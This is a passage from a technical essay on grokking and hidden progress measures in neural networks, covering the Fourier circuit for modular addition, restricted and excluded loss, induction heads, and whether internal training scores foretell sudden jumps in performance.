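3. For each possible answer c, the output weights compute cos(wₖ(a+b−c)) = cos(wₖ(a+b))cos(wₖc) + sin(wₖ(a+b))sin(wₖc). This is 1 when c is the right answer and less than 1 otherwise.
4. The network adds up these scores over several frequencies.

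The same method works modulo 5, where it is easy to follow by hand. Take a = 3 and b = 4, so the right answer is 2. With k = 1 each unit is 72°, and the two angles are 216° and 288°. Their cosines are −0.809 and 0.309, and their sines are −0.588 and −0.951. Step 2 gives

cos(a+b) = (−0.809)(0.309) − (−0.588)(−0.951) = −0.809,

sin(a+b) = (−0.588)(0.309) + (−0.809)(−0.951) = 0.588.

These are the cosine and sine of 144°, which is two units. Step 3 then scores the five possible answers, and repeating everything with k = 2 gives a second set of scores:

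| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with k = 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| Score with k = 2 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Sum | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

One frequency is enough to give the right answer the highest score, but that score is only 0.69 above those of the nearest wrong answers. With both frequencies, the gap is 2.5.

Modulo 113, a single frequency separates the answers far less well. With k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is just short of 113, a full turn. With k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. The network studied in most detail uses the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer, off by 16, would score 2.6.

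Step 2 requires multiplication, part of which happens in the attention heads. A head multiplies the information it carries by an attention weight. In two of the four heads, both the information and the weight are waves of the same frequency, so the output contains the products that the formulas require.

### Evidence for the circuit

The first hint was that almost everything inside the network is periodic. A *Fourier transform* rewrites a table of numbers as a sum of waves. When Nanda and colleagues applied one to the embedding, only six of the 56 possible frequencies had appreciable size. The later parts of the network made significant use of only five of those six, which they call the *key frequencies*. (There are 56 possible frequencies rather than 112 because k and 113 − k give the same cosine.)

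The weights from the neurons to the logits have the form that step 3 requires. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency, reproduce these weights with an error under 0.55 percent of their total size. Along each direction, neuron activity follows cos(wₖ(a+b)) or sin(wₖ(a+b)), which explains 93 to 98 percent of the variance. A weighted sum of five cosines explains 95 percent of the variance in the complete table of logits, which has 113³ (about 1.4 million) entries.

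To test whether the network relies on the fitted part, which a good fit alone doesn't show, Nanda and colleagues also removed parts of the computation and measured the loss again, a method called *ablation*. Removing any one of the key frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing any one of the other 51 did no harm. Removing everything except the key frequencies lowered the test loss by 70 percent, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.2 × 10⁻⁸. Removing the ten directions from the neurons' output raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than giving every answer equal probability. I consider this unusually strong evidence by the standards of the field, since the proposed circuit is both necessary and sufficient for the network's performance.

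Four more networks with different random starting weights used the same algorithm with three or four key frequencies each, but the frequencies differed from run to run. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts that other training settings produce a different circuit, called the "pizza" in contrast to this "clock", and that networks without attention spread the computation across all available frequencies. A measure based on five key frequencies is therefore specific to the kind of network as well as the task.

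### Restricted and excluded loss

Nanda and colleagues turned the ablations into two hidden progress measures. Anyone with the saved checkpoints and the list of key frequencies can compute them:

1. Run the checkpoint on all 12,769 pairs and record the logits. For each possible answer this gives a table with 113 rows for a and 113 columns for b.
2. Rewrite each table as a sum of waves in a and b with a two-dimensional Fourier transform.
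3. For *restricted loss*, keep the constant term and the products of sines and cosines that make up cos(wₖ(a+b)) and sin(wₖ(a+b)) at the key frequencies. There are four such products per frequency, so 20 in all. Set everything else to zero.
4. For *excluded loss*, do the reverse by setting the key frequencies to zero and keeping everything else.
5. Convert the waves back into logits and compute the loss. For excluded loss, use only the training pairs.

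Restricted loss measures how well the network would do if it had only the circuit. A low value at a checkpoint with poor test accuracy means a working circuit is present but something else in the network is outweighing its effect on the output.

Excluded loss measures how well the network would do on its training pairs without the circuit. It assumes that a memorized list of answers has no particular period and so spreads over all the frequencies. Removing the circuit's five frequencies should then barely affect a network that has memorized its training pairs, but ruin the performance of one that computes the answers by rotation. The measure uses the training pairs because memorization helps only there. Ordinary loss on those pairs is low under either method, so it can't show the network switching from one to the other.

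### Three phases

Computed over the whole run, the measures divide training into three phases.

| | Memorization (epochs 0–1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400–9,400) | Cleanup (9,400–14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test loss | high | high and flat | drops suddenly |
| Excluded loss | falls | rises | levels off |
| Restricted loss | high | begins to fall | keeps falling |
| Fourier sparsity | roughly flat | rises slowly | rises sharply |

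In the first phase, the network memorizes its training pairs. Over the next 8,000 epochs, the losses on the training and unseen pairs barely change, while excluded loss shows that the network increasingly relies on rotation to answer the training pairs. Test loss falls suddenly in the third phase, when the circuit is already in place and the network is losing its memorized answers. The network therefore acquires the algorithm before the visible jump. Accuracy computed from the key frequencies alone also supports this, because it improves before ordinary test accuracy does.

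The training gradient must have kept rebuilding the memorized answers throughout the long middle phase, because weight decay alone would have almost erased them. A weight that shrinks by 0.1 percent per update, with no gradient to restore it, halves in about 690 updates, and after 8,000 updates 0.03 percent of it is left. Yet at epoch 9,400 the memorized answers were still strong enough to spoil the network's performance on unseen pairs. The rebuilding could stop once the circuit answered the training pairs well enough on its own.

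Nanda and colleagues offer a similar account in an appendix, which they label as speculation. Memorizing reduces the loss but requires large weights, and at some point weight decay balances the pressure to memorize further. The circuit computes the answer for every pair with smaller weights, so it gradually replaces memorization. They also suggest that progress toward the general solution accelerates, which makes the cleanup sharper.

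Some of the internal measures are not smooth. Fourier sparsity, measured by the Gini coefficient (0 if all frequencies are equally large and near 1 if a few dominate), rises slowly for thousands of epochs and then sharply during cleanup. The sum of squared weights declines smoothly during circuit formation and then drops much faster. Even the curve for restricted loss, one of the two measures built to track gradual progress, bends when grokking begins.

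Part of this may come from the loss function. If only one wrong answer competes with the right one, the loss is ln(1 + e^(−margin)), where the *margin* is the right answer's logit minus the wrong answer's. As the margin rises in equal steps from −10 to −5, 0, 5 and 10, the loss goes from 10 to 5, 0.69, 0.0067 and 0.000045. Losses as small as 10⁻⁷ need a logarithmic axis. On that axis, a margin that rises at a constant rate produces a plateau and then a steep descent, which is a threshold crossing even though the loss is a continuous score.

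Zhao describes grokking in similar terms: test accuracy stays low until the periodic features are present and also connect to the output with enough margin. But the sum of squared weights does not pass through the loss function, and it too drops faster during cleanup. So a steep readout is probably only part of the explanation, and something inside the network does speed up. (As with the disjoint-PolyNet, how abrupt any of these measures looks also depends on its scale.)

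### Why the measures look backward

Computing restricted loss at epoch 5,000 requires knowing the five key frequencies. Nanda and colleagues found them by applying a Fourier transform to the output weights of the finished network. Different starting weights lead to different frequencies, so those from one run can't be reused for the next. Their curves therefore show how soon the eventual solution began to appear, not what an observer could have recognized at the time.

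One version of excluded loss can be used during a run, before anyone knows which frequencies the network will settle on. In a footnote, they suggest computing excluded loss separately for each of the 56 frequencies and taking the highest value, and they report that the resulting curves look broadly similar. This version still requires knowing that the network will use rotation, which people learned by reverse engineering networks that had already grokked. For a task nobody has reverse engineered, there is no list of candidates to try.

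A measure that works during a run may still not predict when the jump will come. In all five runs, memorization was complete by around epoch 1,400, but the timing of circuit formation and cleanup varied. Nobody had established a value of excluded or restricted loss at which test accuracy rises sharply, and the boundaries at 1,400 and 9,400 epochs come from looking at the completed curves. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that "we lack a general notion of criticality" that would allow them to predict the timing in advance. By the definition used here, a hidden progress measure has to predict when performance will change. Their measures precede the change and explain it well, but the published evidence doesn't include a forecast for a new run.

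### What later studies found on the plateau

Later research has examined how early the structure appears and where it comes from. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) looks to the statistics of the training data to explain why gradient descent finds the solution, pointing out that a circuit's ability to represent the solution does not explain this.

In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trace the structure back to the random starting weights. They study a network without attention, in which each neuron has one list of input weights and one list of output weights, each with an entry for every number. Each list is a sum of waves, so at the start every neuron contains a little of every frequency. After training, each neuron has only one frequency left, and the phase of its output wave is twice that of its input wave.

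This happens because the frequencies within each neuron compete. How fast a frequency grows depends on its current size and on how far its phases are from the doubling relation. While the weights are small, the frequencies hardly affect one another, and the one that starts out largest and best aligned outgrows the others. He and colleagues prove this for neurons that square their input. Such a neuron's output multiplies an output weight by the square of an input, so near zero the weights grow at a rate quadratic in their size, as they do in a product of three factors. In this simplified setting, an observer can tell from a neuron's starting weights which frequency it will end up with, so the measures of Nanda and colleagues depend less on hindsight.

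When He and colleagues trained on 75 percent of the pairs modulo 23, with weight decay, they again found three stages, but with different boundaries. In the first, all the frequencies in a neuron grow at different speeds, and the network fits its training pairs with a noisy version of the Fourier solution. It also gets a held-out pair such as (3, 8) right if (8, 3) was in the training set, but it fails on pairs held out in both orders. In the second stage, weight decay prunes the weaker frequencies and the test loss drops sharply. In the third, from around step 10,000, weight decay dominates and slowly raises test accuracy to its final level.

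The size of the weights changes differently in the two studies. In the transformer, the sum of squared weights was already falling before the jump and fell faster during it. In He and colleagues' network, the weights were still growing while the test loss dropped. A fall in total weight is therefore not a general sign of approaching grokking. The measures of Fourier structure, which are tied more closely to the mechanism, agree across the two studies.

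Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, examined networks at the moment of memorization. The networks had one hidden layer of 256 neurons and learned addition modulo 97 from 30 percent of the pairs. At the first checkpoint with 99 percent training accuracy, their accuracy on unseen pairs was zero. Swaroop measured each neuron's strongest frequency and the phases of its input and output waves at that checkpoint, then used these values to build an idealized network that replaced the neurons' waves with perfectly regular ones. Averaged over 15 runs, the idealized network got 85 percent of the unseen pairs right. The same procedure applied to random weights gave about 1 percent, which is chance.

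Much of the difference between 0 and 85 percent comes from the idealization. Swaroop also built networks from scratch with random input phases, where the only link between input and output was the rule that the output phase equals the sum of the two input phases. At the same width, these networks got about 98 percent right. The 85 percent is therefore mainly evidence that many neurons already obeyed this rule at the end of memorization. The sizes of the waves were not yet right. When Swaroop kept the sizes and offsets that the networks had learned, accuracy at this checkpoint was only 37 to 63 percent, depending on the run's settings.

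Swaroop's measure needs no later checkpoint, since it takes each neuron's frequency from the checkpoint being measured. However, it has a serious weakness as a predictor, because it can rise substantially without a jump following. In runs where Swaroop replaced 30 percent of the labels with random wrong ones, the idealized network's score rose from 68 percent at memorization to 96 percent at the end of training, but the real network finished at 0.4 percent. Having most of the algorithm in the weights is evidently not enough for a jump, because the rest of the network also has to stop interfering.

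*Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) found that general-purpose measures of a network's representations also start improving before the jump in modular addition and two other tasks.

In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) made the most careful attempt to choose the measurements in advance. They asked whether a network can keep improving its features, and recover accuracy on unseen pairs, while its training loss stays nearly flat and clearly above zero. This can happen because a network may classify every training pair correctly with only moderate confidence, which keeps the loss positive.

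They used two measures. The *Fourier fraction* is the share of the variation in the hidden neurons' activity that depends only on the sum a + b modulo the prime. It requires no list of key frequencies, so it also applies to networks that use every frequency. For the *refit*, they fitted a new output layer to the hidden activity at a checkpoint, using only the training pairs, and tested that layer on unseen pairs. They never put the new layer into the network.

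The main experiment trained 20 networks with one hidden layer on addition modulo 31, using 80 percent of the pairs for training. Before starting these runs, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan chose to examine updates 4,500 to 12,000. Throughout that period, every network got every training pair right, and its training loss varied by less than 8 percent. Accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to between 92 and 98 percent, and the Fourier fraction rose from about 0.02 to about 0.12. The refit reached 90 percent accuracy by update 6,500 in every run, while the original networks reached it between updates 9,631 and 11,665. The features could therefore support a general solution at least 3,000 updates before the network's own output layer used them well.

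The same refit gave no early warning in a transformer laid out like the one in the original study. Over ten runs modulo 113, it reached 50 percent accuracy later than the network did, typically by 1,200 updates. The ordinary refit weights all 56 frequencies equally, but the transformer carried useful signal on only about eight. When Kumar and Sankaranarayanan limited the refit to the eight strongest frequencies, chosen from the training data alone, it reached 50 percent accuracy before the network in all ten runs, typically by 700 updates. Limiting the network's own logits to those eight frequencies gave about the same lead. This is a version of the restricted measure that doesn't rely on hindsight, and it gives advance notice, although not much in runs of 9,000 to 14,000 updates.

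These experiments used an unusual training method in which every update has a fixed length (apart from the effect of weight decay) however small the gradient is, so weights can keep moving when the loss is flat. Many settings also needed tuning, and in the transformer the training loss rose during the recovery only because of a specially designed output scale that slowly shrank. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan prove that the flat loss and the recovery can occur together, but only from starting weights constructed for the purpose.

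In the construction for one of their theorems, the starting features can already express every possible function of a and b. The refit becomes accurate after a single update because it picks out a better predictor, and the features gain no expressive power. An accurate refit therefore shows that a solution can be read from the features, but not that the network has built a circuit for it.

### Gradual change along one path

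Nanda and colleagues conclude that grokking, "rather than being a sudden shift", comes from the gradual amplification of structured mechanisms and the later removal of memorized ones. Later studies support this order of events. They disagree about details, such as how the total weight changes, but all of them find structure before the jump. The claim that grokking is not a sudden shift is less secure, because the removal is fairly sudden by several internal measures.

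The experiment also makes basin escape, one of the four explanations of a jump, unlikely. A network needs noise or a push to escape a basin. Every update used the same 3,830 pairs, so the only noise came from rounding errors. Optimizers can also produce pushes, and the two-layer transformers in the study showed bursts of instability, but many of the one-layer networks grokked without them.

Restricted and excluded loss can't show whether any attractor appeared or disappeared. A hypothetical model shows why. Suppose the circuit adds c to the margin on every pair. Memorization adds m on training pairs, but on unseen pairs it favors a wrong answer and subtracts m. The loss is ln(1 + e^(−margin)), weight decay shrinks each weight behind m at a rate of 0.001, and c rises so slowly that m always has time to settle.

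In version A, m is a single weight, and

dm/dt = 1/(1 + e^(m+c)) − 0.001m.

The first term falls as m rises and the second grows, so they balance at exactly one value of m for each c. This resting point is always an attractor. As c increases, it moves toward zero, and no resting points appear or disappear.

In version B, m is the product of two equal weights in successive layers, and

dm/dt = 2m[1/(1 + e^(m+c)) − 0.001].

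There are now two fixed points, m = 0 and m = 6.9 − c. When c is below 6.9, m = 6.9 − c is stable and m = 0 is unstable. The two points meet at c = 6.9, and m = 0 is stable for larger values of c. This is a transcritical bifurcation in m, with c as the control parameter.

| Circuit strength c | Restricted loss (A and B) | Excluded loss, A | Excluded loss, B | Loss on unseen pairs, A | Loss on unseen pairs, B |
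|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.007 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| 8 | 0.0003 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.0004 | 0.0003 |

Both versions reproduce the broad pattern in the transformer. Restricted loss falls, excluded loss rises, and the loss on unseen pairs collapses, while the training loss never exceeds 0.006. A researcher who saw just these curves would have little reason to suspect that only one version has a bifurcation. Even in version B, the visible jump comes when c exceeds m, at c = 3.5, and unseen pairs become correct. This is long before the bifurcation, where the two resting points meet.

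In real training, c is part of the state, because the circuit is also made of weights. Version B therefore describes a slow variable acting on a fast one, and the training process as a whole does not bifurcate during the run.

Someone could tell the two versions apart by holding the circuit at c = 8, resetting the memorized part to a small value such as 0.01, and continuing training. The memorized part would grow back to 0.26 in version A and decay to zero in version B.

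## Internal scores recorded during training

Restricted and excluded loss can be computed only after someone has worked out how the finished network solves its task. Many researchers instead save checkpoints during training, compute a simpler internal score for each one, and compare the timing of any change in the score with that of the visible jump. Some scores test for one known component, such as an induction head. Others apply to any network, so in principle they could warn of a jump that nobody has explained yet.

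### The induction circuit

An attention head moves information between positions in a text. At each position it spreads a total weight of 1 over that position and the earlier ones, and it brings in information in proportion to those weights. An induction head does its work together with another head in an earlier layer. Suppose the text so far is "Anna Novak met Anna", with each word a single token:

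1. In the earlier layer, a *previous-token head* adds to each position a record of the token just before it. The position of "Novak" now also holds the information that "Anna" came before.
2. At the second "Anna", the induction head compares the current token with these records. The record at "Novak" matches, so most of the head's weight goes there.
3. The head copies the token it finds, which raises the logit of "Novak" as the next token.

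A one-layer network can't do this, because the weight an attention head gives to a position depends only on the information at that position and at the position the head is attending from. Without an earlier head, the position of "Novak" contains no information about "Anna".

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed the formation of this circuit in 34 transformers, the largest with 13 billion parameters. Because the circuit works for any tokens, they could test for it by generating 25 random tokens and repeating the sequence four times. They then measured how much of a head's attention went to the tokens that had followed earlier copies of the current one. The average is the head's *prefix-matching score*. A head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.03, while a literal-copying head in the 13-billion-parameter model scored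 0.75. An induction head must also raise the logit of the token it attends to, which a separate copying score measures.

They measured behavior with the *in-context learning score*, which compares the loss on the 500th token of a passage with the loss on the 50th. A model that makes good use of earlier text should predict the later token better. The score is in nats, the unit for losses computed with the natural logarithm. An advantage of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

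### An internal score that jumps too

In the models with more than one layer, this advantage was below 0.15 nats until about 2.5 billion tokens of training. It reached about 0.4 nats by 5 billion tokens and stayed there for the rest of training, in both small and large models. In the set of one- to six-layer models that Olsson and colleagues trained for the study, the increase came somewhat earlier, at roughly 1 to 3 billion tokens. The ordinary training loss also had a visible bump during the increase. One-layer models had no bump, never formed induction heads and never gained much in-context learning.

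The prefix-matching scores jumped in the same window as the behavior, so this study alone does not show a gradual internal change behind the sudden one. The score is an internal measurement, but it isn't a hidden progress measure in the sense used here, because it did not change before performance did.

The prefix-matching score could still depend on a variable that changes gradually, because a head turns its raw matching scores into attention weights in the same way as a network turns logits into probabilities. Suppose 90 positions have equal raw scores and the correct position's score is higher by s. The correct position's share of the attention is then eˢ/(eˢ + 90). As s rises in equal steps from 0 to 2, 4, 6 and 8, the share goes from 0.01 to 0.08, 0.38, 0.82 and 0.97. A steadily improving match would thus produce a jump in the prefix-matching score. Experiments that clamp parts of the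 circuit separately can test whether those parts do improve more smoothly.

The connection between the two jumps is better supported than their timing alone would suggest. In a *smeared key* network, each head can mix what a position offers for matching (its key, k) with the key of the position before it:

kⱼ′ = s·kⱼ + (1 − s)·kⱼ₋₁,

where training sets s between 0 and 1. When s is near 0, "Novak" matches as if it were "Anna", so a single head can do the work of two. One-layer networks with this change did acquire in-context learning, and two-layer networks acquired it earlier than usual. This is a real experiment, because Olsson and colleagues changed the design and the jump moved. It does give every head easy access to the previous token, however, which could help mechanisms other than induction.

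They also removed individual heads from saved checkpoints of the small models and measured the loss again. In networks made only of attention layers, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads. They did not run these tests on the full-scale models.

The changes on individual tokens are also consistent with the models learning to copy from earlier text. In a passage from *Harry Potter*, the models got much better at completing "Dursleys" after the name had appeared several times. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then. A general improvement in language modeling would not predict this decline.

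### Shared causes and missing checkpoints

Olsson and colleagues point out that something else might cause both jumps. For example, the network might learn at this moment how to pass information between layers in general, which would make induction heads and many other mechanisms possible. The latent variable would then be the network's ability to combine layers, and the induction heads would be one of its effects. The tests on small attention-only networks make this alternative unlikely in those networks, but it remains possible in large networks, which have many more heads.

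The matching results across models are also less independent than they look. Apart from a set of small models trained on books, models that shared a dataset saw the same text in the same order, and each model was trained only once. The small models' learning rate rose during the first 1.5 billion tokens, which overlaps with their window. Olsson and colleagues do not think a scheduled change caused the jump, but the overlap makes its exact timing harder to interpret.

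The number of checkpoints is a more basic limit. The small models have 200 each, about one every 50 million tokens, so about 40 fall inside the window. The full-scale models have 14 or 15, each at about twice the training step of the one before. For four of the six sizes, the relevant checkpoints are at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one falls between 2.5 and 5 billion. If the heads had formed a billion tokens before the behavior changed, but both events happened between 2.1 and 4.3 billion, they would appear simultaneous. A steady rise across those 2 billion tokens would also look the same as a much faster one.

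*A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) treats the passage of activity through a network's layers as a flow and records two properties of this flow at 19 checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B, an open language model. Both properties jump between steps 256 and 512, and the paper interprets this as a phase transition with the training step as its control parameter. Training step is a reasonable control parameter if the system being studied is the running network and not the training process. But as in the earlier work, the checkpoints are too far apart to show whether the change took all 256 steps or only five, or which property changed first.

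### What counts as a lead

For scores that apply to any network, the practical question is whether they change before, with or after the jump. The answer depends on how the jump and the change in score are dated. The studies below date the jump to the step at which accuracy on unseen examples reaches 90, 95 or 99 percent. In one set of networks described below, accuracy was 37 percent at step 10,000 and reached 95 percent only around step 12,600, so an internal event at step 11,500 could come before or after the jump, depending on the threshold. The date of a gradual change in score is also ambiguous, because its beginning, steepest point and end may be thousands of steps apart.

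An early paper, *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition* (Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo, 2024), measured *redundancy*, the information that several neurons share, and *synergy*, the information available only from several neurons together. O-information is positive when redundancy dominates and negative when synergy does. It is +1 bit for three copies of one random bit. It is −1 bit for two independent random bits and their XOR, because no bit reveals anything about any other but any two determine the third.

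Clauw and colleagues trained networks with 250 hidden neurons on addition modulo 97. They sorted the neurons into ten groups and searched for the most synergistic and most redundant combinations. With low weight decay, synergy rose early in training, fell, and rose quickly again. It was already declining when accuracy on unseen pairs improved, so by their account the rise in synergy precedes the jump. An early peak in synergy seemed to indicate whether a run would grok. Runs with weight decay of 0.1 or 2 had the peak and grokked, while runs with 10 or 50 had lower synergy and did not grok.

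Clauw and colleagues call these results preliminary and ask for statistical tests. Another problem is that anyone who knew the weight decay could have made the same forecast without looking inside the network. Clauw and colleagues also estimate synergy with a Gaussian approximation that uses only pairwise correlations. This approximation can detect the synergy between two numbers and their sum, but it would find none in the example with the product.

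Chou and colleagues used a more recent measure, the *critical dimension*, to describe how well a network's last hidden layer separates inputs with different answers. It is the smallest number of randomly chosen directions onto which the hidden activity can be projected while keeping the groups separable at least half the time, so a lower number means a more robust separation. In modular addition, sparse parity and a task on combining permutations, the critical dimension fell gradually from early in training. About 20 to 80 percent of the total fall came before the jump when they measured it on training examples, and about 5 to 50 percent when they measured it on unseen examples.

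The figures for unseen examples are more informative, because memorizing the training set could by itself separate the training examples. At the lower end of that range, nearly all of the improvement came during or after the jump. When a network with unusually large starting weights was trained on only 1,000 images of handwritten digits, the critical dimension got worse before accuracy rose. Chou and colleagues attribute this delayed rise to the training recipe and do not consider it genuine grokking, but accuracy still jumped without steady improvement in their measure beforehand.

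### Why a lead is not yet a forecast

*Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* (2026) examines a score for how far the parts of a developing circuit have synchronized. An earlier version took the fact that synchronization came before grokking as evidence that the score had detected a circuit. The new version withdraws this interpretation because, in all 179 runs that grokked, the network had also memorized its training set before grokking. Memorization preceded grokking by a wider average margin than synchronization did. Any quantity that changes while a network fits its training examples will change before grokking, whether or not it is related to the solution.

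The same paper applies a better test by checking whether an early event helps predict when the jump will happen. In eight of nine tasks, the gap between synchronization and grokking varied more from run to run than the time of grokking itself. For those tasks, adding the average gap to the time of synchronization would therefore have given a worse forecast than always predicting the average grokking time.

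Some internal scores also change in runs that never grok. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (Mehendale and Chopra, 2026) measures how strongly each hidden unit concentrates on a few frequencies. This score rises before the jump, as expected from the work on modular addition, but it also rose in every network that never grokked. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) proposes the entropy of a network's representations, a measure of how many directions they spread over, as an order parameter for grokking. In some simple networks the entropy collapsed without grokking, so the paper describes the collapse as necessary but not sufficient. This weakens the case for calling the entropy an order parameter, which should differ between networks that grok and those that don't.

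In *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026) report the most explicit test of a warning signal. They tracked the probabilities that a two-layer transformer assigned to the correct answers on 100 fixed training examples, so the method needs no unseen data and no knowledge of the circuit. At each step, they summarized the distribution of the logarithms of these probabilities with 19 quantiles. For each short window of training, they fitted a linear rule for how the quantiles changed from step to step. The rule's remaining error, the *residual*, is small while the outputs change regularly and grows when they stop changing regularly.

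Their main rule raised an alarm when the residual exceeded ten times the run's own baseline in two windows in a row. They tried it on 17 new runs of modular addition, five of which grokked, and also report the results of a looser and a stricter rule:

| Alarm rule | Grokking runs caught | False alarms in other runs | Median lead | Share of alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times baseline, one window | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 steps | 31% |
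| 10 times baseline, two windows | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 steps | 40% |
| 20 times baseline, one window | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | not reported | 40% |

The last column follows from the other counts. Of the runs in which the main rule raised an alarm, only 40 percent grokked, compared with 29 percent of all runs. The lead of 1,068 steps is substantial in runs that typically grokked at around step 3,400, but it comes from four runs, and its 95 percent interval extends from 142 to 2,426 steps. On another group of random seeds, the same rule missed every run that grokked and raised no false alarms, so the threshold does not transfer reliably even within one task.

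Wang and colleagues also compared the residual with the total size of the weights. The size of the weights separated grokking runs from the others almost perfectly, perhaps because the runs differed in weight decay, which acts on the weights directly. But when they set alarm thresholds for both signals using the same false-alarm target, the residual detected three quarters of the grokking runs, with a median lead of about 270 steps, while the size of the weights triggered no alarms. A signal can evidently distinguish the runs that grok without showing when they will do so. Wang and colleagues present the residual as a way to locate periods worth examining and do not claim that it is a general predictor.

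### Dividing a run into phases

Another approach fits a *hidden Markov model* to the recorded scores. The model assumes that a run is always in one of a few hidden states, each producing its own typical range of scores, and that the run moves between states with fixed probabilities. *Latent State Models of Training Dynamics* (2023) used these models to map the states that training passes through for modular addition and sparse parity. Runs on the same task took paths of different lengths through these states, which helps explain why some modular addition runs converged thousands of epochs earlier than others. In that task, the timing of the jump was related to how fast the size of the weights fell right after memorization.

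A comparison presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, *Tracking Training Phases in Compositional Learning with Task-Agnostic Measures*, applied the method to 53 scores that need no knowledge of the task's solution. One test was ordinary modular addition. The other was a multilingual version in which the amount of data per language controlled how much successive jumps overlapped. Once they overlapped, the models recovered the phases less well from all 53 scores. Three did relatively well most consistently:

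- prediction entropy, which is high when the network spreads its probability over many answers
- PCA effective dimension, roughly the number of directions in which the internal activity varies
- the Local Learning Coefficient, an estimate of the network's effective complexity, based on how the loss behaves around the current weights

Recovery also got worse when the hidden Markov model used validation accuracy, the curve in which the jumps appear. Part of the failure may therefore be due to the hidden Markov model rather than the scores. Fitting a model to complete trajectories is also easier than forecasting, because data from after each jump help to locate it.

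Hidden Markov models are also poor evidence that training has distinct phases, because they can only describe a run as a series of separate states. A model with three states, fitted to a score that rose in a straight line, would divide the line into three segments. The phases are a useful summary when they recur across runs, but the method can't show whether the underlying change is gradual.

### Scores that trail the jump

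Several studies have linked grokking to networks becoming simpler. A common measure of this is *effective rank*, which is roughly the number of directions a weight matrix uses. A matrix with ten equally strong directions has an effective rank of 10, and the number falls as a few directions come to dominate.

In Mehendale and Chopra's one-layer transformers, this compression followed the jump, which is evidence that it did not cause the jump. Every network memorized its training pairs within 250 steps, while grokking came anywhere between steps 6,500 and 21,000. Whether grokking came early or late, the effective rank of one central weight matrix fell most steeply about 900 steps after accuracy on unseen pairs reached 95 percent. The compression was still closely tied to grokking, since this rank fell by about 60 percent in networks that grokked, compared with 15 to 23 percent in those that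 only memorized. Forcing matrices to have low rank from the start did not make grokking come sooner, which is also consistent with compression not being the cause.

In simpler networks without attention, Mehendale and Chopra found that an internal score can contain a threshold. They counted how many of the 128 directions in the first layer a network needed to keep 99 percent of its accuracy. Between steps 12,500 and 20,000, this number fell from about 110 to 65, while the number needed to keep the network's outputs within 10 percent of their original values stayed at about 122. The network was still using as many directions as before. It needed fewer to keep its accuracy because its margins had grown, so less exact copies of its outputs still gave the right answers. Any internal score that depends on accuracy can likewise change sharply because accuracy does.

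*At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Truong, 2026) reports the longest lag, in the embedding of small networks that learn addition or multiplication modulo 59. Truong held the total size of the weights fixed at various levels and trained the networks for 200,000 steps. The embedding's effective rank settled near its final value at least 10,000 steps after accuracy on unseen pairs reached 90 percent. The median lag was 17,000 steps for multiplication and 18,000 for addition, about as long as grokking itself had taken. In the networks that grokked addition fastest, effective rank was still about 50 at the jump and eventually fell to about 7, so measuring it at the jump would greatly overestimate the effective rank of the finished solution.

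This lag measures when compression ends, and Truong's definition considers only steps after the jump, so it could never show compression ending first. Much of the compression may come before the jump even when it ends afterward. In a separate comparison without the fixed weight size, 87 percent of the fall in effective rank had happened by the time a standard transformer grokked, compared with 66 percent for a network without attention. Adding LayerNorm, a common operation that rescales the activity inside a network, reduced the transformer's figure to 25 percent. The timing of compression relative to the jump therefore depends heavily on the architecture.

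### What a recording leaves open

Scores recorded during training can show the order of events, if the checkpoints are close enough together, and how closely two quantities vary together across runs. An internal change that comes after the jump is more decisive evidence about cause than one that comes before it. Compression that happens after the jump can't have produced it, although any earlier compression still could have. A change that comes before the jump may be a cause of it, an effect of the same cause, or part of fitting the training set.

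The structure of attractors is even harder to recover, because a single run shows only the states it passed through. Suppose a recorded score x follows an S-shaped curve from near 0 to near 1. Two different systems could produce nearly identical recordings of this curve. In the first, dx/dt = x(1 − x), and x moves away from a repelling point at 0. In the second, dx/dt = 100(c(t) − x), where c(t) is an outside influence that follows the same S-curve, and x stays close to a moving attractor the whole time.

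A small push to x would distinguish the two equations. If x is raised from 0.10 to 0.15, the rest of the curve under the first equation permanently shifts 0.46 time units earlier. Under the second, more than 99 percent of the disturbance disappears within 0.05 time units. Random variation between training batches provides small pushes, but many grokking experiments use the whole training set at every step and so lack this variation.

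Wang and colleagues added the same small random perturbations at different times during training. The perturbations changed the network's short-term course about three times as much when the residual was high as when it was low. Networks are evidently more sensitive around the transition. This could be because the trajectory is leaving a saddle, which would amplify disturbances, or because an attractor is losing its stability, which would let them persist for longer.

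## Interventions during training

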